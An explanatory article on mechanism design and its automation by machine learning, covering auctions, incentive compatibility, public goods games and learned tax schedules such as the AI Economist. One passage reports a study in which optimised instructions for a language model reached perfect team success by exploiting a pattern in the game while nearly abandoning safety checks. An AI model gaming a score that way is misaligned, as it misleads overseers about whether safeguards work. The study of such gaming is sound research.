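# Mechanism design by AI using learned models of the participants

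## Mechanism design and the need to predict how agents respond

Mechanism design is the part of economics and game theory that studies how to choose rules for people who pursue their own interests. Auctions, tax schedules, voting systems and the clearing houses that match organ donors to patients are all such sets of rules, and how well each one works depends on what people do under it. Game theory usually takes the rules as given and works out the behaviour that follows. Mechanism design starts with a desired collective result and works back to rules that would produce it, and is nicknamed "reverse game theory" (Rahme, 2022, *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms*).

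Researchers have recently begun using machine-learning systems to choose rules. Such a system adjusts the rules by trial and error, testing them on a model of the participants. The main open question is whether the rules still align individual and collective interests when applied to real people or firms. The classical theory, which supplied most of the vocabulary, needed no machine learning but also relied on predictions about the participants.

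### Principals, agents and private traits

The principal is the party that sets the rules, and the agents are the people, firms or programs that act under them. Each agent has a private trait, which economists call its type, such as what a bidder would pay for a painting or how productive a worker is. The mechanism turns whatever the agents report or do into an outcome and a set of payments. In 1960 the economist Leonid Hurwicz defined a mechanism as a communication system in which participants send messages and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), written for the Nobel prize that Hurwicz shared with Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson, traces the field to that work.

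The principal also has an objective, which may be a seller's revenue or social welfare (a measure of collective benefit, such as the sum of the agents' payoffs). A principal who knew every agent's traits could compute the best outcome and impose it. In practice, the principal has to ask the agents about their traits, and they have reasons to distort their answers.

Predicting what a mechanism will achieve therefore requires a theory of how agents respond to it. The standard theory is that they play an equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one for each agent, such that no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy.

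### An auction in which honesty is the best bid

In 1961, the economist Vickrey proposed a small change to the ordinary sealed-bid sale in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*. The highest bidder still wins, but pays the second-highest bid. In an example from Garg's *Networks and Markets*, three bidders offer 10, 15 and 12, and the one who offered 15 wins and pays 12.

If a bidder values the item at 15 and the highest rival bid is 12, any bid above 12 wins at a price of 12, for a gain of 3, and any bid below 12 forgoes that gain. If the highest rival bid is 17, a bid of 15 loses and the bidder pays nothing, while a bid above 17 wins at a price of 17, for a loss of 2. The bidder's own bid determines whether it wins but not the price it pays, so no bid does better than 15, whatever the rivals do.

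In a first-price auction, by contrast, the winner pays its own bid. A bidder who bids its full value gains nothing even by winning, so everyone bids lower, and how much lower depends on what the others are likely to do. Vickrey solved a simple case in which N bidders' values are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In equilibrium, each bids (N − 1)/N of its value, which is half with two bidders and four-fifths with five. A bidder who misjudges its rivals may bid too high or too low, and the item may then go to someone who values it less. Vickrey considered it a leading advantage of the second-price rule that bidders don't need to appraise the market at all.

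The argument needs bidders who do not collude and a seller they trust. A dishonest seller could submit a false bid just under the top one, so Vickrey suggested that a trustworthy third party hold the bids.

Economists call a mechanism incentive compatible when reporting the truth is in each agent's own interest. The second-price auction has the property in its strong form, dominant-strategy incentive compatibility. Write θ for an agent's true trait, θ′ for any other trait it might report, r for the reports of all the others, o for the outcome that the mechanism picks and u for the agent's payoff. The condition, which Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, gives in much this form, is

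u(o(θ, r), θ) ≥ u(o(θ′, r), θ) for every agent and every θ, θ′ and r.

Because the inequality holds for every r, an agent can ignore the others' reports, even foolish ones. Few mechanisms have this property. A family of them exists where payments can enter every agent's payoff additively. Outside such settings, a theorem by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite shows that with three or more possible outcomes and no restriction on preferences, the only rule of this kind is dictatorship, in which one preselected agent always gets its favourite outcome.

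### Truth on average, and the freedom to stay out

Much of the later theory uses a weaker condition, Bayesian incentive compatibility, which requires the same inequality to hold only on average over the other agents' traits, given an assumed probability distribution for those traits and truthful reports from the others. *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (Myerson, 2007) includes a worked example small enough to check by hand.

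A seller owns an object worth either $0 or $80 to him. A buyer values it at either $100 or $20. Each knows only their own value and thinks the other's two possible values are equally likely. A mediator asks both for their values, recommends a trade whenever the buyer's is higher, and sets the price halfway between the two. If the seller's true value is $0 and he says so, he sells at $10 or $50 with equal chance, so he expects $30. If he claims $80 instead, he loses the sale to the $20 buyer but sells to the $100 buyer at $90, so he expects $45. He therefore has a reason to lie, and the $100 buyer likewise gains by claiming $20.

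Myerson's repair makes lying less profitable. The $0 seller and the $100 buyer can be called eager, since they would trade at more prices. Two eager traders still deal at $50. When only one side is eager, the trade goes through with probability 5/6, at a price that gives the eager side a profit of $20 and the other side nothing. The $0 seller now expects ½ × 5/6 × 20 + ½ × 50, or $33.33, if he is honest. If he lies, he expects ½ × 5/6 × 80, which is also $33.33, so he has no reason to lie. The drawback is that one time in twelve, a trade that would have benefited both sides fails to happen.

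The reluctant traders in this plan just break even by design. A participation constraint requires that no agent be worse off for taking part, since people can usually walk away. Here it caps the profit the plan can give the eager side at $20.

The plan also depends on the assumed fifty-fifty odds. Suppose seven in ten buyers are eager, and sellers know it. The $0 seller then earns $40 by being honest and $46.67 by telling the lie, so the mechanism rewards lying even though it was incentive compatible under the assumed odds. Robust mechanism design looks for rules that still work when assumptions like this are wrong.

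### The revelation principle

According to the revelation principle, for any outcome that agents reach in equilibrium under any mechanism, there is a mechanism that asks them directly for their traits, makes truthful answers an equilibrium, and reaches the same outcome in that equilibrium. A designer can therefore confine the search to mechanisms that ask for the truth, because a more elaborate game that involves bluffing cannot produce a better equilibrium outcome.

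The proof of the revelation principle starts with any mechanism and one of its equilibria, and adds a mediator. Each agent reports its trait to the mediator, which then sends the message that an agent with that trait would have sent in equilibrium, even if that message misstates the trait. In the two-bidder auction where the winner pays its own bid, a bidder who values the item at 0.80 reports 0.80, and the mediator bids 0.40. Lying to the mediator could help only if the bidder could have gained by departing from its own strategy in the original auction, and in equilibrium it could not. The principle also covers hidden actions, such as effort that an employer cannot observe. In that case the mediator also recommends actions, and the mechanism must make it worthwhile for agents to follow the recommendations as well as to report honestly.

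Myerson's version needs agents who play a rational equilibrium, a mediator they trust to follow the announced plan, and reports that reach the mediator separately and in confidence. Without confidentiality, an agent could gain by lying. In the repaired bargaining plan, a $0 seller who learned that the buyer had reported $100 would expect 5/6 × $80, about $67, from claiming $80, but only $50 from honesty. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences points out a further limit, which is that the same mechanism may have several equilibria. The principle guarantees that the good one exists, but not that agents will end up in it.

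The mediator in the proof also has to know how every agent would have bluffed. A prediction of behaviour sits inside the theorem.

### A public goods game

Individual and collective interests can conflict even when no one has private information, and public goods are the standard example. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer et al., 2022) uses a laboratory version of this problem. In its simplest form, four players each hold 10 coins and decide how many to put into a common fund. The experimenter multiplies the fund by 1.6 and pays it back to the players. The mechanism is the rule for dividing the fund among them.

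Under equal sharing, each contributed coin becomes 1.6 coins, of which each player receives 0.4. Contributing a coin therefore leaves the giver 0.6 of a coin worse off, even though the group's total rises by 0.6. If all four players contribute everything, the fund grows to 64 coins and each player ends with 16. If one player contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything, that player ends with 22 coins (the 10 kept plus a quarter of 48) and the others end with 12. Contributing nothing is the best response to anything the others do. If all four players reason this way, each keeps 10 coins, and the group misses the 24 extra coins that full contribution would have produced.

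If each player instead receives 1.6 times their own contribution, the best response is to contribute everything, and all four end with 16 coins. The multiplication factor and the players' selfishness are the same as before, so the new division rule alone removes the conflict.

Koster and colleagues tested these rules on 756 people, who played ten-round games in groups of four. As the theory predicted, contributions fell under equal sharing and rose under proportional return. Perfect reasoners would have gone to zero or ten coins in the first round, but these players' contributions changed gradually because they had to learn each rule by playing under it.

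### Searching for mechanisms by computer

Vickrey and Myerson derived their mechanisms by hand, for broad classes of problems. In *Complexity of Mechanism Design* (2002), the computer scientists Conitzer and Sandholm proposed having a computer design a new mechanism for each problem, an approach now called automated mechanism design. The input lists the agents, their possible traits, the probability of each trait, the payoff from each outcome to an agent with each trait, and the principal's objective. The output is the mechanism that scores highest on the objective among those in which telling the truth is an equilibrium. The search can skip all other mechanisms because of the revelation principle. Since the mechanism only has to work for the listed traits, it can sometimes escape general impossibility results such as Gibbard and Satterthwaite's.

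One of their examples has three outcomes, A, B and C, and two agents. The first agent has one of two equally likely traits. With the first trait it values the outcomes at 1, 2 and 0, and with the second at 8, 2 and 0. The second agent has a single known trait and values them at 0, 0 and 4. A mechanism assigns an outcome to each of the first agent's two possible reports, so there are nine possible mechanisms. Five of them give the first agent a reason to lie. The best of the other four picks B for the first trait and A for the second, with an average welfare of 5. Choosing B or C with equal probability for the first trait raises this to 5.5 and still gives the agent no reason to lie.

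Nine candidates are easy to check, but the number grows quickly because a mechanism must name an outcome for every combination of reports. Two agents with ten possible traits each and the same three outcomes already allow 3¹⁰⁰ mechanisms, a number with 48 digits. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that finding the best mechanism without coin tosses is NP-complete even for two agents, so nobody knows a reliably fast method for it. Allowing coin tosses helps here too, because the unknowns become probabilities and the truthfulness conditions become linear inequalities in them. Linear programming, a standard and efficient technique, can then find the optimum. In the example above, the program has 300 unknowns and about 2,000 inequalities.

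This helps only when there are few agents, because each additional agent multiplies the number of combinations. Selling several items increases the number further. With k possible values per item, n bidders and m items, there are k^(nm) combinations, as *Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design* (2026) notes, and the program needs a variable and a truthfulness constraint for each. Five values per item, two bidders and three items make 15,625 combinations. *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (2017) reports that a linear program of this size ran for 69 hours, while a neural network took about nine hours to learn an auction for the same setting. Five bidders and ten items would make roughly 9 × 10³⁴ combinations. Deriving the auction by hand helps little, since even the case of two bidders and two items remains only partly solved, according to Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues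 (2025) in *Deep mechanism design*.

### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning avoids listing the combinations. In this branch of machine learning, a program observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule that maps states to actions, and training adjusts the policy so that the total reward over time goes up. The program does not know in advance how its surroundings react or what earns reward; it finds out by trying. It therefore has to divide its trials between exploration, which means new actions that might turn out better, and exploitation, which means actions that have already paid. For mechanism design the learner is the principal. Its action is a rule, or one round's payments under a rule, and its reward is the social welfare that results once the agents have responded. (Most of the machine-learning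 literature calls the learner itself "the agent"; here the word keeps its economic meaning.)

This method requires obtaining a reward a great many times. Koster and colleagues judged that training their system on live players would have been prohibitively slow and expensive, so they trained it on simulated ones.

### A score is as good as the prediction behind it

A mechanism's merit has always depended on how participants behave under it, and simulation makes this dependence explicit. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences lists choosing the equilibrium criterion "that will be used to predict the participants' behavior" among the steps that come before any optimisation. Conitzer and Sandholm's program takes its prediction as input, as a table of traits, probabilities and payoffs and the assumption that agents maximise those payoffs. More computing power improves the program's search but does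 not improve the table.

The public goods game shows how much a rule's score depends on the predicted behaviour of the players. The principal can score the two division rules by the coins that the group holds after one round. If the players are perfect best responders, equal sharing scores 40 and proportional return scores 64. If they habitually put in half their coins under any rule, both score 52, and the principal has no reason to prefer either. In reviewing work that uses simulated economies to compare policies, Tacchetti and colleagues conclude that such results can be trusted only as far as the simulated economy is plausible and fits the data reliably. A learning system that compares many candidate rules faces this limit at every step, because it scores each rule by how the modelled agents would respond, and that score is accurate for real agents only as far as the model is.

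## Stating the design problem: goal, powers, information and constraints

Before a learning system can search for a mechanism, its builder has to write down what the principal wants, which rules it may change and how the agents will respond. Let φ be the numbers that define the mechanism, such as tax rates or payment shares, and let π be the agents' strategies, one for each agent. W(φ, π) is the resulting social welfare and uᵢ(φ, π) is agent i's payoff. The problem has two levels, one inside the other:

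choose φ to maximise W(φ, π*),

where uᵢ(φ, π*) ≥ uᵢ(φ, π′) for every agent i and every π′ that differs from π* only in i's own strategy.

The second line is the equilibrium condition, which makes π* depend on φ. This is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and followers respond after seeing it. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that writing a reward function for a single learning program is the same problem with one follower. With more followers, the principal has to predict an equilibrium among them instead of one agent's best choice.

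Changing φ affects the principal's objective both directly and through the agent's response. *Scalable Principal-Agent Contract Design via Gradient-Based Optimization* (2025) makes this distinction for employment contracts. A larger bonus costs the employer more, and it may also change how hard the employee works.

A small change in a mechanism can cause a large change in a participant's response. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives an example with one agent and three levels of effort, which cost him 0, 1 and 2. The principal cannot see his effort, only a result worth 0, 1 or 7 to her. No effort always yields 0. Moderate effort yields 1 or 7 with equal probability, and high effort yields 7 with probability 5/6 and 1 otherwise. Her best contract pays him 3 for a result of 7 and nothing for any other. He is then indifferent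 between high and moderate effort, since high effort leaves him 2.5 − 2 = 0.5 on average and moderate effort leaves him 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. She keeps 3.5 on average if he chooses high effort, but only 2.5 if he chooses moderate effort.

So the problem is incomplete until it specifies how agents break ties. Dütting and colleagues follow the usual convention that agents break ties in the principal's favour, which gives a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (Wei, Han and Fu, 2026) also covers the weak version, in which agents break ties against the principal and she has to plan for the worst case. In this example the choice hardly matters, because paying 3.01 instead of 3 makes high effort strictly better for the agent and costs the principal almost nothing.

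A game with several agents may also have several equilibria, and a small extra payment will not always select the good one. *Large Legislative Models* (Gasztowtt, Smith and colleagues, 2024) replaces π* with a draw from an "oracle", a procedure that takes φ and returns a response, and the principal maximises average welfare over the draws. The paper defines these responses as equilibria, but the outer search would run just as well on any other source of predicted behaviour, including a neural network trained to imitate recorded human choices.

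### Powers, information and limits

In the public goods game, the principal sets each player's share of a fund. The principal in *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) sets income-tax rates in a simulated economy, choosing one of 21 rates for each of seven brackets, which allows about 1.8 billion schedules. The principal in Wei and colleagues' model can offer every follower a separate bonus for each action in each situation. Some design problems don't involve money, such as the team coordination and facility location tests in *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025).

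A principal with more freedom can reach a higher optimum. In the effort example, a contract that pays the agent a fixed fraction of the result earns the principal at most 3, compared with 3.5 for the best contract of any form. Dütting and colleagues still see good reasons to use such simple contracts, because optimal ones are often opaque, sometimes pay less for a better result, and are sensitive to small errors in the assumed costs and probabilities. A builder can also limit how much the rules change at once. Social Environment Design, a framework for policy-making by AI that Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) propose in *Position*, caps the distance between the old φ and the new one.

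What the principal can observe limits the rules it can enforce. Zheng and colleagues' tax planner observes incomes, possessions and market prices but not skill, so if a skilled agent who works little earns the same as an unskilled agent who works long hours, it has to tax both at the same rate.

The public goods game is even harder if the principal sees only the total in the fund. Suppose all four players contribute everything and one of them then holds back a coin. The fund's payout falls by 1.6 coins. The principal cannot tell who held back, so to deter all four it would have to cut each player's payout by at least one coin, or four coins in all. A rule that always pays out the whole fund can take away only 1.6. Bengt Holmström proved more generally in 1982 that when a team shares its output, no sharing rule can both balance the budget and make efficient effort an equilibrium, and *Incentive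 Contracts and Peer Effects in the Workplace* (2024) restates this result. A firm can get around this by paying every worker the full value of any extra output and recovering the money through fixed charges.

Extra information does not always help. When Gasztowtt and colleagues replaced everything that Zheng and colleagues' planner observes with constants, the planner's performance did not change, which suggests that a fixed tax schedule was good enough in that economy. Koster and colleagues deliberately gave their principal no memory of earlier rounds. This kept its rule simple enough to draw as a two-dimensional surface and prevented it from tracking any one player's history.

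The builder must also decide how often the principal acts. The tax planner sets rates once every simulated year, during which the agents act 100 times. High earners learned to shift income between years so that more of it fell into brackets with low rates.

Budget balance, the requirement that payments in and out add up to zero, can conflict with truthfulness. Suppose the three bidders who offered 10, 15 and 12 in the second-price auction are siblings dividing an heirloom, so no outside seller collects the winner's 12. If they split the money equally, each receives 4. The sibling who bid 12 could then raise the price to 14 by bidding 14, and receive 4.67 instead. Tacchetti and colleagues note that a truthful and efficient auction has to give up strict budget balance, and that researchers have trained neural networks to return as much of the surplus to the bidders as possible while preserving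 the incentive to bid truthfully.

A designer can sometimes ignore the participation constraint. A player in the public goods game can always keep the initial 10 coins, and the agent in the effort example can accept the contract, do nothing and lose nothing. The simulated tax economy has no action for leaving, so its planner doesn't have to account for high earners emigrating, as a real government would.

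### Reports and observed actions

For mechanisms that ask agents for reports, as auctions do, incentive compatibility is a precise constraint on φ.

In many learned mechanisms, agents report nothing and are rewarded for their actions, such as contributing three coins, which cannot be true or false. Contract theorists still use the term "incentive compatible", but Dütting and colleagues apply it to any action that is best for the agent under a given contract. Every contract makes some action incentive compatible, so the property does not distinguish good contracts from bad ones. The principal has to find out which behaviour a rule induces, and whether agents can collect the reward without doing what the rule was meant to encourage.

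In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) studies a game in which each agent must choose among options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only another agent can discover which one, by paying for a check, and post a warning. The score depends mostly on safe final choices. Malenfant used an automatic method to rewrite the instructions of Muse Spark 1.1, a model from Meta, to raise that score. Team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the rate of paid checks fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. A principal who looked only at team success would have thought the incentive for checking was working perfectly. In fact, the optimised instructions exploited a pattern in the game, that the most attractive option was always the unsafe one. Success dropped to 12.5% when Malenfant broke that pattern and to zero when he reversed it.

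In some problems, agents both report private traits and take actions. Economists have mostly studied private traits and hidden actions separately, according to *Contracts with Private Cost per Unit-of-Effort* (2021), although the revelation principle covers the combination. *Learning to Lead* (2025) describes a version in which an agent reports a trait, the principal responds, and the agent then acts. An agent deciding whether to lie will also consider how it will act later, so a test that tries false reports but assumes the agent obeys afterwards can miss the most profitable lie.

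### A sharing rule solved by hand

The four-player public goods game is simple enough to solve both levels on paper. Koster and colleagues describe a family of division rules with one adjustable number, w, between 0 and 1. Player i contributes cᵢ coins out of 10 and receives

yᵢ = 1.6 × [w × cᵢ + (1 − w) × aᵢ],

where aᵢ is the average contribution of the other three. Proportional return is the case w = 1, and equal sharing is w = 1/4.

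The budget balances for every w. Each contribution counts for one third of its value in each of the other three players' averages, so the four averages add up to the total contribution, C, and the payouts sum to 1.6 × [wC + (1 − w)C] = 1.6C.

On the inner level, the player ends the round with 10 − cᵢ + yᵢ coins. Contributing one more coin costs 1 and returns 1.6w, since aᵢ does not depend on the player's own choice. A selfish player therefore contributes everything if w is above 0.625, where 1.6w exceeds 1, and nothing if w is lower.

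On the outer level, the group's total wealth is 40 coins when w is below 0.625 and 64 coins when w is above it. At exactly 0.625 the players are indifferent, so the total could be anything from 40 to 64.

In this game, w affects total wealth only through the players' behaviour, because the payouts just move coins between players. The total is also flat on both sides of the jump, so a learning system that starts at w = 0.3 and tries small changes gets no information about which way to move w. Simulated players who respond gradually would give the system a slope to follow.

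Malenfant tested whether agents really switch at a threshold like this in a simplified version of his game. A language model either keeps a sure reward of 0.35 or pays a cost k for a check that secures a team reward of 1. The model receives a share of the team reward, so a selfish model should pay for the check only when its share exceeds 0.35 + k. Malenfant varied the cost and the share over 3,015 decisions per model. The switching points of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Nemotron-3 Ultra were within 0.03 of the prediction on average. Muse Spark 1.1 and Claude Fable 5 paid for the check more than half the time at every share tested. Fable 5 paid in 97.9% of the decisions where doing so lowered its own payoff, although it had correctly identified the option with the higher private payoff. A principal that assumed selfishness would have offered Fable 5 a larger share to induce checks that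 it would nearly always have made anyway.

### What to maximise

With equal endowments, every w above 0.625 leaves each player with 16 coins, so the players have no reason to prefer one of these values to another. If one player instead starts with 10 coins and the others with 2 each, a distribution that Koster and colleagues also used, the threshold for selfish players is still 0.625, but w now affects how many coins each player gets.

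| | w = 0.25 | w = 0.7 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richer player's final coins | 10 | 12.16 | 16 |
| Each poorer player's final coins | 2 | 4.48 | 3.20 |
| Sum of payoffs | 16 | 25.6 | 25.6 |
| Equality × total coins | 8 | 17.9 | 12.8 |
| Smallest payoff | 2 | 4.48 | 3.20 |

The sum of payoffs ignores distribution, so it scores w = 0.7 and w = 1 equally. Equality times productivity, one of the objectives in Zheng and colleagues' tax economy, distinguishes them. Equality runs from 0, when one agent owns everything, to 1, when all own the same amount. Productivity is the sum of incomes, for which we substitute the total number of coins. The resulting score is higher at 0.7 than at 1 and peaks at an even lower w, just above the threshold. At w = 0.63, however, a contributed coin returns only 1.008 coins. If real players contribute only when they get at least 1.05 back, nobody contributes and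 the total falls to 16. Including equality in the objective therefore leads the principal to choose a w where a small error in the agent model does the most damage.

Equality times productivity also leaves out effort. Agents in the tax economy dislike labour, so longer hours can raise the score while making them worse off. Zheng and colleagues' other objective is a weighted average of the agents' own payoffs, which account for their dislike of labour, with more weight on agents who have less. That weighting is itself a judgement about fairness. Zhang and colleagues list two more possible objectives. One is to maximise the smallest payoff, which neglects everyone except the worst-off agent. The other is to maximise Nash welfare, the geometric mean of all payoffs, which penalises very low payoffs without ignoring the rest.

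If players vote for whichever option pays them more, w = 0.7 would beat w = 1 by three votes to one. The richer player loses 3.84 coins and each poorer player gains 1.28, but the count would be the same if the loss were ten times larger, because a majority vote doesn't measure the size of gains and losses. Koster and colleagues still trained their redistribution system to win votes because they did not want researchers to choose the objective based on their own views of fairness.

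### Who decides

Zhang and colleagues would let participants vote on the objective itself. In each round of Social Environment Design, the participants report their values, and a voting rule uses the reports to choose a welfare function from a preset list. The principal then changes the economy's rules to maximise that function, the participants live under the new rules for a while, and the next round begins from the resulting state of the economy. In their example, players pick apples, which stop growing back in an area once it has none left, and the principal taxes the harvest. The principal's objective is η times the total harvest plus (1 − η) times the harvest of the worst-off player, where η is the average of the players' selfishness. The proposal came with code but no experimental results.

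Koster and colleagues' participants chose between two mechanisms by vote after ten rounds under each, so they knew from experience what they were choosing. Someone who votes for an objective such as "equality" does not know which taxes will follow, but a vote on objectives leaves the principal free to find rules that no voter would have thought of. Somebody still has to draw up the list of objectives, and Zhang and colleagues' voting rule can also give weight to the principal's own preferences.

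Koster and colleagues raise a standard objection to majority rule against their own method, that it lets the many exploit the few. They reply that the problem is less acute in their game because the disadvantaged outnumber the advantaged, and that a builder could write protections for minorities into the objective, much as countries write them into law. The first reply would not apply to a population with a poor minority. Zhang and colleagues avoid committing to majority rule. Tacchetti and colleagues suggest choosing voters by sampling the affected groups or drawing representatives by lot, and using voting rules that consider voters' full rankings. They also hope language models can help people deliberate, because they think voting alone is a limited form of democracy.

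None of this guarantees honest voting. Zhang and colleagues allow for untruthful reports and leave open whether a principal could make honesty even approximately worthwhile. Suppose two players in the apple game want an η of 0.5 and a third wants 0.8. If all three report honestly, the average is 0.6. If the third reports 1 instead, the average rises to 0.67, closer to what that player wants. Using the median would remove this incentive to exaggerate, since it stays at 0.5 either way, but it only works when the objectives lie along a single line. With three or more objectives in no natural order, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem rules out a comparable fix.

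## Training against simulated agents that maximise reward

Once the objective is settled, the builder still has to supply π*, the agents' response to each candidate mechanism. One way, which needs no behavioural data, is to give each simulated agent a payoff function and a set of possible actions, and let it use reinforcement learning to find the actions that maximise its payoff under the current rules.

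Simulated agents that maximise reward can respond to rules that nobody has tried. Records of past behaviour come from past rules, and people may act differently under new ones. Economists call this objection to policy forecasting the Lucas critique. Zheng and colleagues argue that their tax simulation avoids the problem because its agents adapt as the taxes change. That is true of the agents' behaviour, but their payoff functions are still the builder's guess about what people want.

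### The AI Economist

This line of work began with Zheng and colleagues' AI Economist, which appeared in 2020 and was revised for a journal in 2022. In its standard form, four agents move around a grid of 25 by 25 squares, gather wood and stone, and use one unit of each to build a house. A house earns its builder between 10 and 30 coins, depending on the builder's fixed skill. Agents can also trade wood and stone on a market, at prices from 0 to 10 coins. Moving, gathering, trading and building all require labour, which lowers an agent's payoff. Coins raise the payoff, though each extra coin adds less than the one before. Agents with little building skill learned to gather and sell materials, and the most skilled learned to buy materials and build, although nobody had programmed these occupations.

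The planner's seven tax brackets copy those of the 2018 US federal income tax, with one coin standing for $1,000, so the top bracket begins at about 510 coins. At the end of each year, the simulation collects the tax and shares it out equally.

Zheng and colleagues trained the planner and the agents together in stages. In the 2020 version, the agents first trained without taxes. The researchers then introduced taxes with a cap on every rate, and raised the cap from 10% to 100% over the first 54 million of 400 million simulated steps. In the 2022 version, they gradually introduced labour costs, then taxes. They also gave the planner an extra reward for randomness, which kept its early tax rates close to random. The agents therefore experienced a wide range of tax schedules before the planner began to optimise. The planner failed to improve when it started optimising too early.

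The main rival was a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez derived in 2001 for the best marginal tax rate at a given income:

rate = (1 − G) / (1 − G + α × e).

G is the weight the social objective gives to money in the hands of people above that income. α compares the number of people around that income with the number above it. The elasticity, e, is the percentage by which people's income rises when the share they keep of each extra coin rises by one per cent. If G is 0.2 and α is 2, the formula gives a rate of 31% for an elasticity of 0.87 and 12% for an elasticity of 3.

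In the simulation, a standard regression on the four agents' incomes and taxes put the elasticity at about 0.87, but the formula produced the highest welfare when Zheng and colleagues used a value of about 3. Much of the mismatch comes from trade. The formula assumes that one person's response to a tax does not change anyone else's income. In the simulation, a higher rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins led the best builder to buy less wood and stone. Prices fell, and the two least skilled agents earned less, although neither earned close to 204 coins.

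The formula's assumptions hold in a simpler economy, where 100 agents each decide once how much to work and do not trade. There the planner learned nearly the same taxes as the formula and reached the same welfare, which is good evidence that the training can find a known optimum. In the full economy the planner did better than the formula, and in 2020 Zheng and colleagues reported a gain of 16% on equality times productivity. The 2022 version reports gains of over 12% with four agents and 8.6% with ten. On the average of payoffs weighted towards the poor, the gains were 8% and 2%. The later comparison was stricter because it used the elasticity that worked best for the formula instead of the one from the regression, and this may explain part of the drop.

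The learned taxes followed no familiar pattern. With four agents, rates were highest for incomes between 39 and 160 coins and lowest in the brackets just below and above that range. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot explain such schedules intuitively, and consider this a drawback to using them in practice.

The high earners learned to shift income between years, which lowers their total tax when a higher bracket has a lower rate. Suppose the rate is 50% on the first 100 coins and 10% on anything above. An agent that earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 100 in total, while one that earns 200 in the first year and nothing in the second pays 60. Agents did this under the learned taxes and Saez's formula, which both put lower rates on some high incomes, but not under the US schedule, where rates only rise. The learned taxes still raised the most revenue. An analysis that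 treats each year separately would have missed the loophole. The best argument for simulated agents that pursue only reward is probably that they can find such loopholes before real taxpayers do.

### A test with volunteers

In 2020, Zheng and colleagues also tested the taxes on people. They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to play the game in groups of four for real money. They used one fixed tax schedule from the simulations without retraining it, but cut the bracket limits to a third because people produced less than the simulated agents. They also removed trading from the game because none of the trading interfaces they tried was usable enough.

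The planner was trained to maximise equality times productivity. On that measure, the learned tax schedule scored about the same as Saez's formula, and its only statistically significant improvement was over the economy without taxes. In a second batch of games, it scored significantly higher than all three alternatives on a different measure, welfare weighted towards the poorest players.

The question remains open because the 16% gain did not reappear, and a game without trade could not test the interactions that had given the learned taxes much of their advantage. The researchers dropped 14 of the 125 games because the group had produced fewer than 1,000 coins. They had reason to suspect lost connections and idle players, but they were also measuring productivity. People also behaved in ways the simulated agents did not, such as blocking others' access to resources or trapping them in corners.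 The 2022 version's results include no human trial.

Newer algorithms replace the AI Economist's staged joint training with procedures that provably converge under stated conditions, but they have been tested on much smaller problems than designing a tax system.

### Why learning on both levels at once is unstable

Zheng and colleagues' planner and agents update at the same time, although the paper describes an inner and an outer loop, so each learns in an environment that the other keeps changing. Work that used to pay may stop paying when the planner changes the tax rates, and the same rates produce a different level of welfare once the agents change how they work. Early in training, both sides also act partly at random. An agent that has barely learned to earn may face a very high random tax and stop working, which gives the planner misleading evidence about which taxes help. Even with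 the staged training, the planner's reward varied widely at first.

Simultaneous learning can also converge to a poor outcome. For example, an employer gains 1 for each unit of a worker's effort, e, and pays a bonus of b per unit, so her profit is (1 − b) × e. The worker's payoff is his bonus minus half of his effort squared, so his best response is e = b. If the employer anticipates this response, she expects a profit of b × (1 − b), which peaks at 0.25 when the bonus is 0.5. But if she adjusts the bonus in small steps and treats his current effort as fixed, she always expects a smaller bonus to save money. She keeps cutting it, he keeps reducing his effort in response, and both their payoffs fall to zero.

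### A slow outer loop with new learners

Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022), in *The Good Shepherd*, hold the mechanism still while the agents learn. Their procedure repeats four steps:

1. Draw a new set of simulated agents with random starting strategies.
2. Let them play many times under a fixed mechanism. After each game, every agent shifts its strategy slightly in the direction that raises its own payoff.
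3. Add up the principal's reward over all these games.
4. Adjust the mechanism slightly in the direction that raises this total.

During the second step, the rules stay fixed while the agents learn. Each round starts with new agents, so habits that earlier agents formed under earlier rules do not count towards the mechanism's score. Because the total covers the whole learning period, a mechanism scores higher if agents learn to cooperate quickly under it.

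The fourth step requires an estimate of which changes would improve the mechanism. If the whole simulation consists of differentiable functions, software can compute the derivative through every game and every learning step. Otherwise, the procedure runs many inner loops, each with a different small random change to the mechanism, and adjusts the mechanism towards the changes that gave better results. This second method treats the agents as a black box, but it takes a lot of computation. In the experiments on two-player games, it used 10,000 outer updates, each with 256 inner loops of 50 learning steps, or 128 million games for one mechanism.

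Balaguer and colleagues tested the procedure on twelve standard two-player games. The trained player matched the best of several well-known strategies in eleven games and clearly beat them all in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They also trained a small neural network to divide the fund in the public goods game with unequal endowments. It produced more welfare than four simpler rules: equal shares, random shares, shares proportional to coins contributed, and shares proportional to the fraction of the endowment contributed.

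The network also did better with 236 groups of human players. When a player dropped out, however, the software substituted random moves. Balaguer and colleagues excluded those moves, which made up 39% of all responses, from the analysis, but the remaining players had still played in games that included them.

### Differentiating through the agent's learning step

A principal can learn from far less play if it can calculate how an incentive will change what an agent learns. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, showed how to do this calculation for a group without a central principal, in which every agent can reward the others.

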